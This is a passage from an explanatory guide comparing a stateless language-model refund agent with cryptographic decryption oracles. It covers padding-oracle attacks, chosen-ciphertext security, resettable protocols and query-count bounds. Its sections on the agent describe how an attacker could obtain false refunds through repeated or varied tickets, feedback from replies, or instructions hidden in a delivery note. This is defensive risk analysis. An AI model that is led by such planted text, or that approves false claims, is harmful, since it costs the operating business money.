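This works if the server behaves identically on both paths, but many servers did not. In *The ROBOT Attack* (2017), Böck, Somorovsky and Young reported that 27 of the 100 most popular web domains had servers vulnerable to variations of Bleichenbacher's attack. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key. They relied on visible differences in how servers behaved, not on timing measurements. Some servers let the connection time out for one kind of message but not for another, while others reset the connection or sent an error twice.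 They described the countermeasures in the TLS 1.2 standard as "incredibly complex" and were not surprised that developers had made mistakes.

A general-purpose library cannot safely return a fresh random secret for an invalid message, because an attacker who can see the output could submit the same encrypted message twice. Only a valid message would produce the same result both times. Kario therefore proposed implicit rejection, in which the library calculates a false message from its private key and the encrypted message. The false message looks random to the attacker but is always the same for the same input, so the library can answer repeated queries consistently without remembering earlier ones.

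Implicit rejection also has to take the same time whether the padding is valid or not. When NSS adopted it, the measurable timing difference fell from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds. Kario recommends the method only where developers cannot remove the old padding format.

For CBC encryption, Vaudenay recommended checking that a message is authentic before looking at its format. TLS receivers had to process the padding before they could check the MAC, because senders computed the MAC before adding the padding. If the MAC covers the padded message, the receiver can check it first and reject every altered message at that point. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid MAC, so they know in advance that every forged message will be rejected and learn nothing from the reply. SSH2, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, already used this order when its MAC was switched on.

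TLS 1.3 removed both RSA key exchange and CBC encryption in 2018, twenty years after Bleichenbacher's paper. By then, few people still needed RSA key exchange. Böck and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that only about 1% of its connections used it.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Other protocols still allow the old RSA padding, and developers keep finding new oracles in software that uses it. Red Hat's list includes 2025 fixes to Java and Ruby. In July 2026, Mbed TLS's *Timing side-channel in RSA PKCS#1 v1.5 decryption (CVE-2026-50587)* (2026) disclosed a leak in the code that handled errors after decryption. Software vulnerable to Vaudenay's attack also still turns up. OSV's *CVE-2026-32935* (2026) describes a timing leak in the CBC decryption of phpseclib, a PHP library.

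In some cases, other code switched off or undid a working protection. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-28490* (2026) describes how Authlib, a Python library for logins and access tokens, undid the random replacement that its underlying library had implemented correctly. OpenSSL (2026) found that its functions for decrypting secure email had explicitly disabled implicit rejection. It has turned the protection on in newer versions, but older ones remain exposed because the full repair would change how decryption behaves for programs that depend on them. OpenSSL rated the problem low severity because it knew of no application that would give a remote attacker the necessary replies.

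Fixing an oracle does not always undo what an attacker gained from it. GitLab compares a 2026 flaw in Microsoft's ASP.NET Core, a framework for building websites, to a padding oracle in an older version from 2010. An attacker who used the flaw to pose as a privileged user could have gotten genuine access tokens from the website. Those tokens would still work after the operator installed the update, unless the operator also replaced the encryption keys.

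In August 2026, the Python library cryptography, one of those Kario had attacked, needed another repair. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-69247* (2026), its functions for decrypting secure email reported failures in several distinguishable ways, and an attacker could also tell the failures apart by timing. OSV's *CVE-2026-69247* (2026) adds that an attacker could exploit this only through a service, such as a mail filter, that automatically decrypted untrusted messages and answered many adaptive queries. The shop's refund agent is also this kind of service.

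## Compare the agent with a decryption oracle

Bleichenbacher and Vaudenay attacked servers that kept no record of earlier queries, but not every stateless service is vulnerable to repeated queries. Cryptographers have proved that some encryption schemes stay secure even when a server decrypts almost anything the attacker sends and remembers none of it. The refund agent works under similar conditions, but most of the reasons these schemes are secure do not apply to it.

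### The chosen-ciphertext game

Cryptographers define security as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands in for the system under attack. In *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, Naor and Yung built the first public-key scheme proven to withstand these attacks. Their game goes as follows.

1. The challenger generates a public key e and a private key d, and gives e to the attacker.
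2. The attacker sends ciphertexts (encrypted messages) one at a time. The challenger decrypts each with d and returns the result, which the attacker can use in choosing the next.
3. The attacker names two messages, m_0 and m_1.
4. The challenger picks one of them at random, encrypts it with e and sends the attacker the result, called the challenge.
5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages the challenge contains.

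Anyone can guess correctly half the time, so only success beyond that counts. Cryptographers call the excess the attacker's advantage, and Naor and Yung measure it as

|Prob[success] − Prob[failure]|.

An attacker who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02. An attacker who is wrong 51% of the time has the same advantage, because they could reverse every guess.

The definition of security also uses a security parameter n, which roughly corresponds to the length of the key. A scheme is secure if, as n grows, every efficient attacker's advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every fixed power of n. An advantage of 2^(−n) meets this condition, but an advantage of 1/n² does not. An attacker is efficient if its running time, and therefore its number of queries, grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

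This test is strict because the attacker chooses the messages. If a ciphertext reveals anything about its contents, the attacker can pick two messages that differ in exactly that respect. Encryption must also be randomized, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matched the challenge.

In this version, the queries stop before the challenge arrives. Naor and Yung mention that it is nicknamed the "lunch-break" attack, after someone who uses the decryption machine while everyone else is out, hoping to read messages that will be sent later. Rackoff and Simon (1992), in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, objected that real attackers have no reason to stop there. In the strongest game they consider winnable for the defender, the attacker keeps sending queries after seeing the challenge, and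 the challenger will decrypt anything except the challenge itself. This is the full adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. Bleichenbacher's attacker recorded somebody's encrypted secret first and sent the million queries afterwards, so a proof of security against only lunch-break attacks would not have ruled out his attack.

Phan and Pointcheval (2004) counted the queries before and after the challenge separately and found that no number of queries on one side can replace a query on the other. They also found that, if fully secure schemes exist, some schemes can withstand a certain number of queries but fail with one more.

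### Secure decryption without memory

In Naor and Yung's scheme, the sender encrypts the message under two different public keys and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. The proof shows the receiver that this is true without revealing anything else. The receiver decrypts the message only after checking that the proof is valid.

Either of the two private keys can decrypt a valid message, and the security argument depends on this. Suppose an attacker could win the game. Someone who held only one of the private keys could answer all the attacker's queries and use the attacker to break the ordinary encryption under the other key, without any decryption oracle. If the ordinary encryption is secure, no such attacker can exist.

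This argument assumes that the underlying encryption is secure against someone who only listens, and that there is a suitable proof system in which sender and receiver share a random string. The argument also covers only the lunch-break game. Rackoff and Simon handle later queries by making the sender prove knowledge of the message and sign the whole package. Attackers then learn from the oracle only what they already had to know to write the query. Their version assumes a trusted centre that issues everyone's keys, and it needs trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret.

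The receiver in these schemes is a stateless defender, since its private key does not record earlier queries. The SSL servers that Bleichenbacher attacked were also stateless, and they failed. Secure and insecure oracles therefore differ in how much a query can achieve, not in whether they have memory. In a secure scheme, the attacker's advantage remains negligible even after all the queries, however cleverly chosen. For example, a random guess at a 128-bit message authentication code has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, so someone who sent a billion forgeries a second for a century would still have practically no chance of success.

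A common concern about stateless agents is that the attacker can always try again. The same is true of a good decryption oracle, where retrying does no harm because each attempt is almost certain to fail.

Memory would still help the receiver reject replays. A stateless receiver accepts a copy of an old message as readily as the original, and the game leaves this problem out by forbidding the attacker to submit the challenge. Rackoff and Simon note that preventing replays would require some "timeliness" constraint on messages. If an encrypted message orders a $50 payment, a stateless bank that receives ten copies will pay $500, although nobody has broken the encryption. The refund agent has the same problem with repeated tickets.

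### Resetting a party that uses randomness

Decryption is a simple case because the receiver answers each query in one step. In a longer exchange, an attacker might interrupt the other party, return it to its starting state and try a different continuation. In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (2000), Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues studied this problem with smartcards in mind. An attacker could reset an ordinary smartcard to its initial state by cutting the power, and the card might then make the same random choices again.

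One of the protocols they discuss lets a prover show that a number z is a square modulo n, meaning that z = x² mod n for some x, without revealing x.

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends r² mod n.
2. The verifier replies with 0 or 1, chosen at random.
3. If the reply was 0, the prover reveals r. If it was 1, the prover reveals x × r mod n.

The verifier squares the answer and compares it with r² or with z × r². If z is not a square, no prover can correctly answer both of the verifier's possible replies, so a cheating prover passes each round at most half the time and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. The verifier learns only r or x × r in each round, and neither reveals x without the other.

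Now let n = 35 and x = 3, so that z = 9, and suppose the prover is a smartcard that picks r = 4. The verifier sends 0 and receives 4. After a reset, the card picks 4 again, and the verifier sends 1 and receives 12. Dividing 12 by 4 gives the secret, 3. According to Canetti and colleagues, none of the zero-knowledge protocols then known was secure against resets.

Their repair works without giving the card a memory. The verifier must first commit to its questions, which fixes them without revealing them. The prover applies a pseudorandom function to this commitment and uses the output instead of fresh random numbers. The function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. An attacker who resets the prover and sends the same commitment gets the same choices from the prover and has to reveal the same questions, so the second run only repeats the first. If the attacker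 sends a different commitment, the prover's choices have no visible connection with the earlier ones, and the attacker learns no more than from a new conversation.

This basic design hides which of several possible secrets the prover used, which is a somewhat weaker property than zero-knowledge. Canetti and colleagues get full resettable zero-knowledge by building the same idea into a longer protocol. They assume that nobody can efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find k from g and g^k mod p when the numbers are large. The attacker may reset the prover many times, up to a limit bounded by a power of the security parameter. A shorter protocol, with a fixed number of messages, requires a stronger form of the assumption and verifiers who register public keys in advance.

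The first version, by Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (1999), had a gap in one argument, and later errata added the condition that the statements to be proved must all be different.

Resets also undermined a common way for smartcards to identify themselves, in which the card proves that it knows a secret. A verifier who can reset the card can extract that secret, as in the example with 35. Canetti and colleagues suggest using a resettable protocol in which the card proves a statement that an impostor could not prove. Bellare et al. (2001) later studied identification when the attacker can run several copies of the prover at once and reset any of them.

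### Goals that need memory

Goyal and Sahai, in *Resettably Secure Computation*, extended these results from proofs to computation in general. They showed that a stateless device can run a secure protocol for any efficiently computable task with a user who can reset it. Their result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers the case where the device cannot reset the user. However, their definition of security lets the user run the protocol any number of times, because a stateless device cannot limit the number of runs.

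For some tasks, unlimited runs reveal the secret that the protocol is meant to protect. Goyal and Sahai give the example of Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. If one party is a device that the other can reset, the other can enter a different amount each time and halve the range of possible fortunes with every answer. Finding a fortune of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar would take about 20 runs, even though the protocol leaks nothing beyond its intended output.

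Other tasks are safe to run any number of times. Goyal and Sahai describe a device that signs a message it cannot read, provided the message satisfies some condition P. A user who runs it a thousand times gets a thousand signatures on messages that satisfy P, which is what the owner meant to allow.

The refund agent has tasks of both kinds. If it could check without error whether a parcel had arrived, it wouldn't matter to the shop how often people asked. But a rule such as "at most $50 per order" limits a total, and a customer can get around it by splitting the claim into smaller ones.

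Research on hardware tokens, which are small devices that users can query but cannot open or alter, shows more precisely what memory adds. In *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens*, Goyal, Ishai and colleagues (2010) showed that parties who exchange tokens with memory can carry out any joint computation securely, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Stateless tokens cannot offer that in general, because such an attacker could query a token until they had learned everything it does. Stateless tokens are enough if the attacker's computing power is limited and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. This is a much weaker requirement than the discrete logarithm assumption.

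One-time programs need memory that no assumption about hard problems can replace. A user can run such a program on a single input of their choice and never again, and it could serve as an electronic coin that nobody can spend twice. *One-Time Programs*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, points out that software alone cannot do this because anyone can copy a program and run the copy. The paper adds very simple memory devices, each holding two keys, k_0 and k_1, and a single bit that starts at 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, changes it to 1 and outputs the key. Any later request produces an error.

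Each device has to remember only one bit, which records whether someone has already used it. Without that bit, a user could ask for k_0 and then for k_1. Goldwasser and colleagues use these devices to convert any efficient program into a one-time program. They assume that one-way functions exist, that nobody can tamper with the bit, and that keys the device never reads do not leak.

*Towards Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou, 2018) describes a quantum exception. The user receives a stateless token holding two secrets, together with n quantum bits. Measuring the quantum bits one way gives a password for one secret, and measuring them another way gives a password for the other. Either measurement spoils the quantum bits for the other, so the user has only a very small probability of getting both passwords. The token needs no memory because the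 user's quantum bits record that the choice has been made.

The proof covers fewer than 0.114n adaptive queries, where n is the number of quantum bits, so 10,000 quantum bits allow fewer than 1,140 queries. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, but it requires a tamper-proof token that accepts only non-quantum input. Broadbent and colleagues had earlier claimed security against any polynomial number of queries, but a referee found an error in that proof. They still conjecture that the earlier claim is true.

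### The agent and the oracle point by point

The table compares the refund agent with a decryption oracle that has a proof of security in the adaptive game.

| Point of comparison | Secure decryption oracle | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inputs | Any ciphertext except the challenge | Any ticket, including exact repeats |
| Rule | Fixed while the key stays the same | Fixed while the model and policy stay the same, but with random variation |
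| Record of earlier queries | None | None |
| What comes back | The decrypted message or a rejection | Text, a refund or none, and timing; sometimes nothing |
| Secret key | Yes, and the attacker does not have it | None that honest customers have and liars lack |
| Inputs that would succeed | A negligible share, or too hard to find | Unknown, and probably many |
| Proved bound on success | Yes, under stated assumptions | None |

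The agent's attacker has slightly more freedom to choose inputs, because the shop has no equivalent of the forbidden challenge. But the attacker cannot choose everything, because the shop's software adds the order details and a customer cannot normally change what the courier recorded.

The order details are also the closest thing the shop has to a key. In a decryption game, an attacker who knows the whole design can still fail because they don't have the key. A liar asking for a refund can describe the same missing parcel as an honest customer, and if the courier's record doesn't settle the matter, the agent has to judge by the story. An attacker may also be able to rent the same model and practise on it with queries that the shop never sees. An attacker without the private key can't practise this way against a decryption oracle.

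The number of successful inputs matters just as much. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, up to 1% of first attempts succeeded, depending on the model. A message authentication code that gave forgers a 1% chance of success would be less than seven bits long, which is too short to be secure.

Successful tickets probably also come in clusters. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai et al., 1998) studies non-malleability alongside secrecy. In a non-malleable scheme, an attacker cannot turn one ciphertext into another with usefully related content. Bleichenbacher's attack depended on doing this when it multiplied the hidden message by s. Ordinary language is very malleable. A customer who has found a successful ticket can change the name, the product and half the wording, and the new ticket will often contain the same argument. A shop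 that blocked only the exact text would therefore gain little.

The shop can measure how often its agent approves false claims, but only on tickets that somebody has tried. A cryptographic proof covers every efficient attacker, including those using methods not yet invented, because a successful attack would also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. Talking a language model into a refund does not require solving such a problem, so this argument does not extend to the agent.

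### What the agent's attacker gets back

The game gives its attacker the full decryption of almost any query, which is more than most real servers reveal. A scheme that is secure in the game therefore remains secure, at least in principle, even when a server's replies are detailed. The padding oracles leaked much less per query, but attackers still broke the encryption by combining the replies. Nobody has proved that detailed replies from the agent are harmless, so it matters what the attacker can observe.

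The agent's written reply can reveal the most. An attacker can learn which fact decided the case from a refusal that cites the courier's delivery record, or what was missing from one that asks for a photograph. This information is hard to withhold because honest customers need it too.

*Actions.* Whether the refund arrives gives the attacker at most one bit of information, but that bit shows whether the attempt worked, and the shop cannot hide a payment from the person who receives it. An agent with more tools has more visible actions, such as sending an email, changing an address or passing the ticket to a human.

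*Timing.* An agent that looks up a record or calls its model a second time usually takes longer to answer. The delay may last seconds, whereas Kario worked with differences of less than a microsecond. But the load on the model's servers also affects response times, and a delay alone may not tell the attacker much.

An attacker who plants instructions in a document may never see what the agent does with them. For example, if the attacker hides text in a delivery note attached to another person's order, the agent replies to that person. The attacker learns the outcome only if the agent's action produces something they can see, such as a payment or a message to an address they control.

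An attacker who expects no reply can still practise beforehand on their own tickets. This resembles the lunch-break game, in which all the queries come before the real target. A customer who keeps sending tickets about one order is closer to Rackoff and Simon's attacker, who can keep sending queries after seeing the target. Operators should probably test an agent in both situations, since resistance in one does not guarantee resistance in the other.

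Replies from an agent are also harder to interpret than replies from a padding oracle. Manger's attacker could calculate the next query from each answer, but a refused ticket is not precise enough for that. The story, the amount or the tone may have caused the refusal, and any reason the model gives may not be the real one. A long reply can therefore leak less than its length suggests. But the refund attacker needs only one successful ticket and does not have to reconstruct a secret piece by piece.

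### Varying replies and changing models

One could reasonably object that a language model is a poor match for a fixed oracle, because its replies vary and its supplier replaces it every few months. An attacker might learn little about today's answer from yesterday's.

Random variation does make it harder for the attacker to learn from the agent's responses. If the agent approves one version of a ticket 10% of the time and another 20% of the time, the attacker has to send both many times to detect the difference, just as timing attacks on TLS require repeated measurements to overcome noise.

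But variation also gives the attacker extra chances. If an agent always treated the same ticket the same way, resending a refused ticket would never work. If the agent instead approves a bad ticket 10% of the time, a customer who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one refund, without learning anything or changing a word.

The shop could use part of the fix from resettable zero-knowledge. If the model's supplier supported it, the shop's software could derive the model's random choices from the ticket and a secret key, so an exact copy of a ticket would always get the same answer. A customer who changed one word would still get a new random draw. In the protocol of Canetti and colleagues a new draw reveals nothing useful, but at the shop it gives the customer another chance of a refund.

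Updates offer better protection, although they are less thorough than a change of key. A new key is unrelated to the old one, so what an attacker learned about the old key doesn't help against the new one. A new model may share much of its training with its predecessor, and the shop will often keep the same policy, so some old tickets may still work. An update can also make the agent easier to fool, and the shop has to test the new version to find out. An attacker who needs only an afternoon can also easily finish between two updates.

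Neither point removes the similarity to an oracle, because the agent's rule and its probabilities stay the same between updates.

### Proofs that depend on assumptions

Most of the proofs above show that a scheme is secure if a particular problem is hard. Mathematicians have generally not proved that the problem is hard, so the contrast between a proved bound and a measured rate can make cryptography look more certain than it is.

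On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so an attacker's real chance of success was always higher than people had believed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so it is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses affect discrete logarithms or any other assumption mentioned here. They said they see no immediate threat to the public.

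A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

Even so, cryptographers are in a better position than the shop when something like this happens. They can identify the assumption that failed, list the systems that depend on it and switch to a scheme built on a different one. Anthropic and OpenAI recommend doing so. The newer US post-quantum standards rest on mathematics that does not share these weaknesses, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. The refund agent's resistance to false stories does not rest on an assumption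 that anyone could state exactly and test. If it fails, the shop can retrain, replace or restrict the agent, but it cannot prove that the next version will do better.

The comparison with a decryption oracle therefore accurately describes the attacker's access. The shop should assume that an attacker can choose every word of a ticket, keep every reply and come back as often as their resources allow. But it should not assume that the agent has an oracle's guarantee. A secure decryption oracle doesn't need to count its queries, because even an enormous number adds almost nothing to the attacker's chances. With success rates anywhere near 1%, the number of tickets matters a great deal, and a stateless agent can't count them.

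## Estimate how many queries an attack needs

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on their goal. A customer who sends one false claim after another needs to get lucky once. An attacker who wants $50 from the refund agent can use any ticket that works, while someone trying to steal a password needs one particular string. Each case needs a different calculation, and using the wrong one can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude.

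### Repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so q attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^q. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^q ≤ qp.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for language models that get several independent tries at the same task. The simpler expression qp is an upper limit and is close to the exact value when qp is well below 1.

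If p is 1% and the attacker has 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker will succeed once on average, but has a 37% chance of never succeeding.

Now let p be 2^−128, the chance of guessing a 128-bit key at random. With 2^40 attempts (about a trillion), the attacker's chance is about 2^40 × 2^−128 = 2^−88, or roughly 3 in 10^27. Making the key one bit longer halves this chance and takes almost no extra work. To halve the refund agent's p, the shop would have to prevent half of the agent's mistakes.

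The formula also gives the number of attempts an attacker needs. When p is small, that number is about 0.7/p for an even chance of success and about 4.6/p for a 99% chance. If the refund agent approves one in a thousand false claims (p = 0.1%), the attacker needs about 700 attempts for an even chance and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

| Tickets sent | Chance of at least one undeserved refund | Average payout at $50 each |
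|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | $1 |
| 693 | 50% | $35 |
| 4,603 | 99% | $230 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | $500 |

The agent is equally reliable in every row. A customer who writes 20 tickets by hand will probably get nothing, while one who sends 10,000 with a program is almost certain to get paid. Each ticket earns five cents on average, so the attack is profitable only if sending a ticket costs less than that.

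### If the attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that earlier attempts do not change the chances of later ones. If either assumption is wrong, the result can be too high or too low.

The estimated chance of success is too high if p varies between goals and the attacker can pursue only one. Suppose half of all false claims always fail because the courier's record disproves them, and tickets about the other half succeed 0.2% of the time. The average is still 0.1%, but a customer who sends 10,000 tickets about one randomly chosen claim has only a 50% chance of a refund.

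Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of variation to explain published data. For each task, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, however, the average of this chance over many tasks fell much more slowly, because a few tasks had tiny success rates.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, with two parameters α and β. The average p is then α/(α + β). If β is large, the average chance of failing q times in a row is close to

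(β/(β + q))^α.

With α = 0.5 and β = 499.5, the average p is again 0.1%. After 20 tickets, the average chance of success is 1.9%, which a tester could hardly distinguish from the 2% in the table. After 10,000 tickets, it is only 78%, and reaching 99% would take about five million tickets instead of 4,603.

An attacker who can switch to a different claim each time isn't held back in this way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the formula for queries that each have their own success rate:

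1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_q).

Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest success rates, which a small test can miss. If one wording in a thousand always worked and the others never did, the average success rate would be 0.1%, but a test of 100 random wordings would find nothing about 90% of the time. They therefore measured the success rate of each test query and extrapolated from the highest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assumed that attackers do not adapt.

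The retry formula's result is too low if the attacker learns from the replies, as attackers did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. The table's payouts are also too low for an attacker who resends a successful ticket, because that ticket's p may be far above 0.1%.

The upper limit qp holds even when attempts are not independent, so it also covers an adaptive attacker, as long as p is the highest chance of success any attempt can have given everything the attacker has learned by then. A cryptographic proof can establish such a p, but the shop's own tests cannot, so the shop's result for q = 10,000 applies only to blind retrying.

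### Identifying one secret

Some attackers want a specific secret, such as a key or a password. If the secret has K equally likely values, identifying it takes log2 K bits of information. Let I be the leakage per query, the most bits of information one reply can reveal about the secret. After q queries, the attacker has learned at most qI bits.

An attacker who is willing to be wrong sometimes can manage with slightly less than log2 K bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much less. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking how much uncertainty remains after the final guess. Finding out whether the guess is right takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, finding the right answer takes at most another log2 K bits. The attacker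 can therefore be missing at most 1 + e log2 K bits on average, and the replies must have supplied the rest:

q ≥ ((1 − e) log2 K − 1)/I.

For a 128-bit secret, yes-or-no replies that leak at most one bit each, and an allowed error of 1%, this gives 0.99 × 128 − 1 = 125.72, so the attacker needs at least 126 queries. The true minimum is 128. With 127 replies, an attacker can distinguish at most 2^127 cases, half of the possible secrets, so they would be right at most half the time.

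Under the retry formula, a trillion guesses at a 128-bit secret are practically useless. The two results are compatible because a server that only confirms complete guesses almost always returns "no", so each reply leaks far less than one bit. Doubling K doubles the number of guesses needed, but it adds only about one query to an attack that halves the possibilities with each query.

Suppose the refund agent's prompt contained a discount code of eight random letters. There are 26^8 such codes, which gives about 37.6 bits of uncertainty, so the attacker would need at least 37 yes-or-no replies to identify the right one. But the agent answers in sentences, and a single reply could contain the whole code.

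Scarlett and Cevher prove that the bound also applies to adaptive attackers if each reply depends only on the secret and the current query, apart from fresh random variation. A stateless defender meets this condition. The value of I must cover the most informative reply at any point in the attack. In Vaudenay's attack, the server's first answer about a byte has a 1 in 256 chance of being yes, so it carries about 0.037 bits. Using that figure for I would give a minimum of about 1,690 queries for an eight-byte block, but the attack needs only 1,024 on average because each no rules out a value and makes the next answer more informative. With I = 1, the minimum is 63, which is correct but far below the attack's average.

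The bound is based only on information, not computing power. In RSA, the public key and the encrypted message already determine the original message, so an attacker with unlimited computing power would not need the server. Manger's attack uses about 1,100 queries for a 1024-bit key, close to the 1,013 that the bound gives for an unknown 1024-bit number. The comparison shows how efficient his attack is, but it does not rule out an attack that uses fewer queries.

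*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) applies the same bound to language models and measures their leakage under several settings. It also gives a shorter version, log2(1/e)/I, which is unreliable for simple yes-or-no questions. If one truthful reply settles such a question, the attacker needs one query, but the shorter formula gives seven for an error e of 1%.

### Finding any input that works

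The customer who wants a refund doesn't need to know the agent's exact rule. Many different tickets may succeed, and each might work against many versions of the agent. If each ticket works against at most N of the K possible versions, a variant of Fano's inequality replaces log2 K with log2(K/N), which can be very small even when K is large.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a similar bound for attacks on classifiers. Their attacker knows the task and the training method but not the training examples, so many different classifiers are possible. Let s be the largest share of these classifiers that a single attack would beat. An attacker who may fail with probability e needs at least

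log2((1 − e)/s)

yes-or-no queries. With q such replies, the attacker can end up choosing between at most 2^q different attacks. Each beats at most a share s of the classifiers, so 2^q × s must be at least 1 − e.

The shop can consider all the agents its attacker thinks are possible, with different models, policies and settings. If the best single ticket would beat 1% of them, the minimum is seven queries for a 1% error. If it would beat half of them, the minimum is one query. An attacker who can rent the same model has fewer possible agents to consider, so the minimum may fall further. The attacker's ignorance of the refund agent's exact rule therefore gives the agent almost no guaranteed protection. The agent may still be hard to fool, because the attacker has to come up with a good ticket.

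For some classifiers the minimum is much higher. Głuch and Urbanke study one that gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. On a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because a reply about one region reveals almost nothing about the others. They suggest that linear classifiers and neural networks may be far less secure. A language model is probably less secure too, because people want it to treat two wordings of the same request alike.

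The shop can't use lower limits like these to work out how quickly an attacker could succeed. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey of search methods, gives an upper limit for an attacker who has a list of candidates. If at least one of them works against every possible version of the defender, trying the list in random order takes at most (L + 1)/2 queries on average, where L is the length of the list. With 20 candidate tickets, that is 10.5 queries. This limit holds however complicated the agent's rule is.

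Search takes even fewer queries if the replies show partial progress. Suppose exactly one of M inputs works and each reply reveals only whether the attacker has found it. Trying the inputs one by one takes (M + 1)/2 queries on average, and no method does better. Remembering earlier replies only saves the attacker from repeating a failed input. If each reply can instead take one of k values, depending on how close the attempt was, the minimum can fall to about log2 M/log2 k. Vaudenay's attack also relied on partial progress, since the server confirmed each byte separately.

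Suppose a false refund claim succeeds only if the agent accepts three separate details, and each version of a detail has a 10% chance of being acceptable. A ticket with three new details then has a 0.1% chance of success, so an attacker who retries blindly needs 1,000 tickets on average. If the replies show which details the agent accepted, the attacker can keep those and change one of the others, which takes about 30 tickets on average. With 20 tickets, this feedback raises the chance of a refund from 2% to 32%. The gain would probably be smaller with a real agent, whose replies are less consistent, but a test that sends a fixed list of tickets would not detect it at all.

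### Learning to evade a spam filter

Researchers have proved how well a few much simpler defenders withstand adaptive queries. These results do not apply directly to a language model, but they show what an attacker can do to a fixed rule just by observing its answers.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied spammers who can send test messages to a filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer wants to get an ideal message past the filter with as few changes as possible. Many spam filters are linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message, such as a particular word, and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries a spammer needs against such a filter is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

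If the features are continuous numbers, the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter. If the features are either present or absent and every change counts equally, the attacker can find a message that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one. In the second case, even working out whether a feature ever affects the filter's decision is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The attacker can therefore find a nearly optimal message without learning the whole rule.

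Lowd and Meek also tested two filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could change. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and never more than 50%. The attacker found no word that affected the result in 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. An attack can still need many queries when the number grows polynomially, but polynomial growth rules out the kind of protection that a 128-bit key provides.

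They also describe a rule that is practically impossible to search. It blocks every message except two, and the attacker knows only the one that is less desirable to them. Finding the other would take a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. The refund agent cannot use this rule, because honest customers describe their problems in many ways and the agent has to accept many of them.

### Sketches and Bloom filters

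A linear sketch is a short summary of a long list of numbers. A program stores r weighted sums of the n numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and uses these sums to estimate properties of the whole list, such as its overall size. Programs usually choose the weights at random, and the estimates are reliable as long as the inputs do not depend on those weights.

Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that this reliability disappears if someone can choose inputs after seeing earlier estimates. With polynomially many queries, an attacker can find inputs for which the estimate is badly wrong. The attacker doesn't see the weights but gradually learns from the estimates which changes to the list the sketch cannot detect. The result holds even if the program has unlimited computing power and adds fresh randomness to its answers. It fails only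 when r is almost as large as n, and the sketch then saves hardly any space.

Cryptography does not help here, because the attack runs in polynomial time. Hardt and Woodruff also point out that linear sketches are stateless. One remedy is to choose new weights after each answer, but a program that keeps only the old sketch may not have the data to compute a new one.

Later work estimated more precisely how many queries an attack needs against sketches that estimate how many different items a list contains. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) reports attacks that use about k² queries against essentially all mergeable sketches of this kind, where k is the size of the sketch. One general defence keeps several independent sketches and combines their answers, without recording who asked what. It needs about √t copies to withstand t adaptive queries, so 10,000 queries would require about 100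 copies and a million queries about 1,000.

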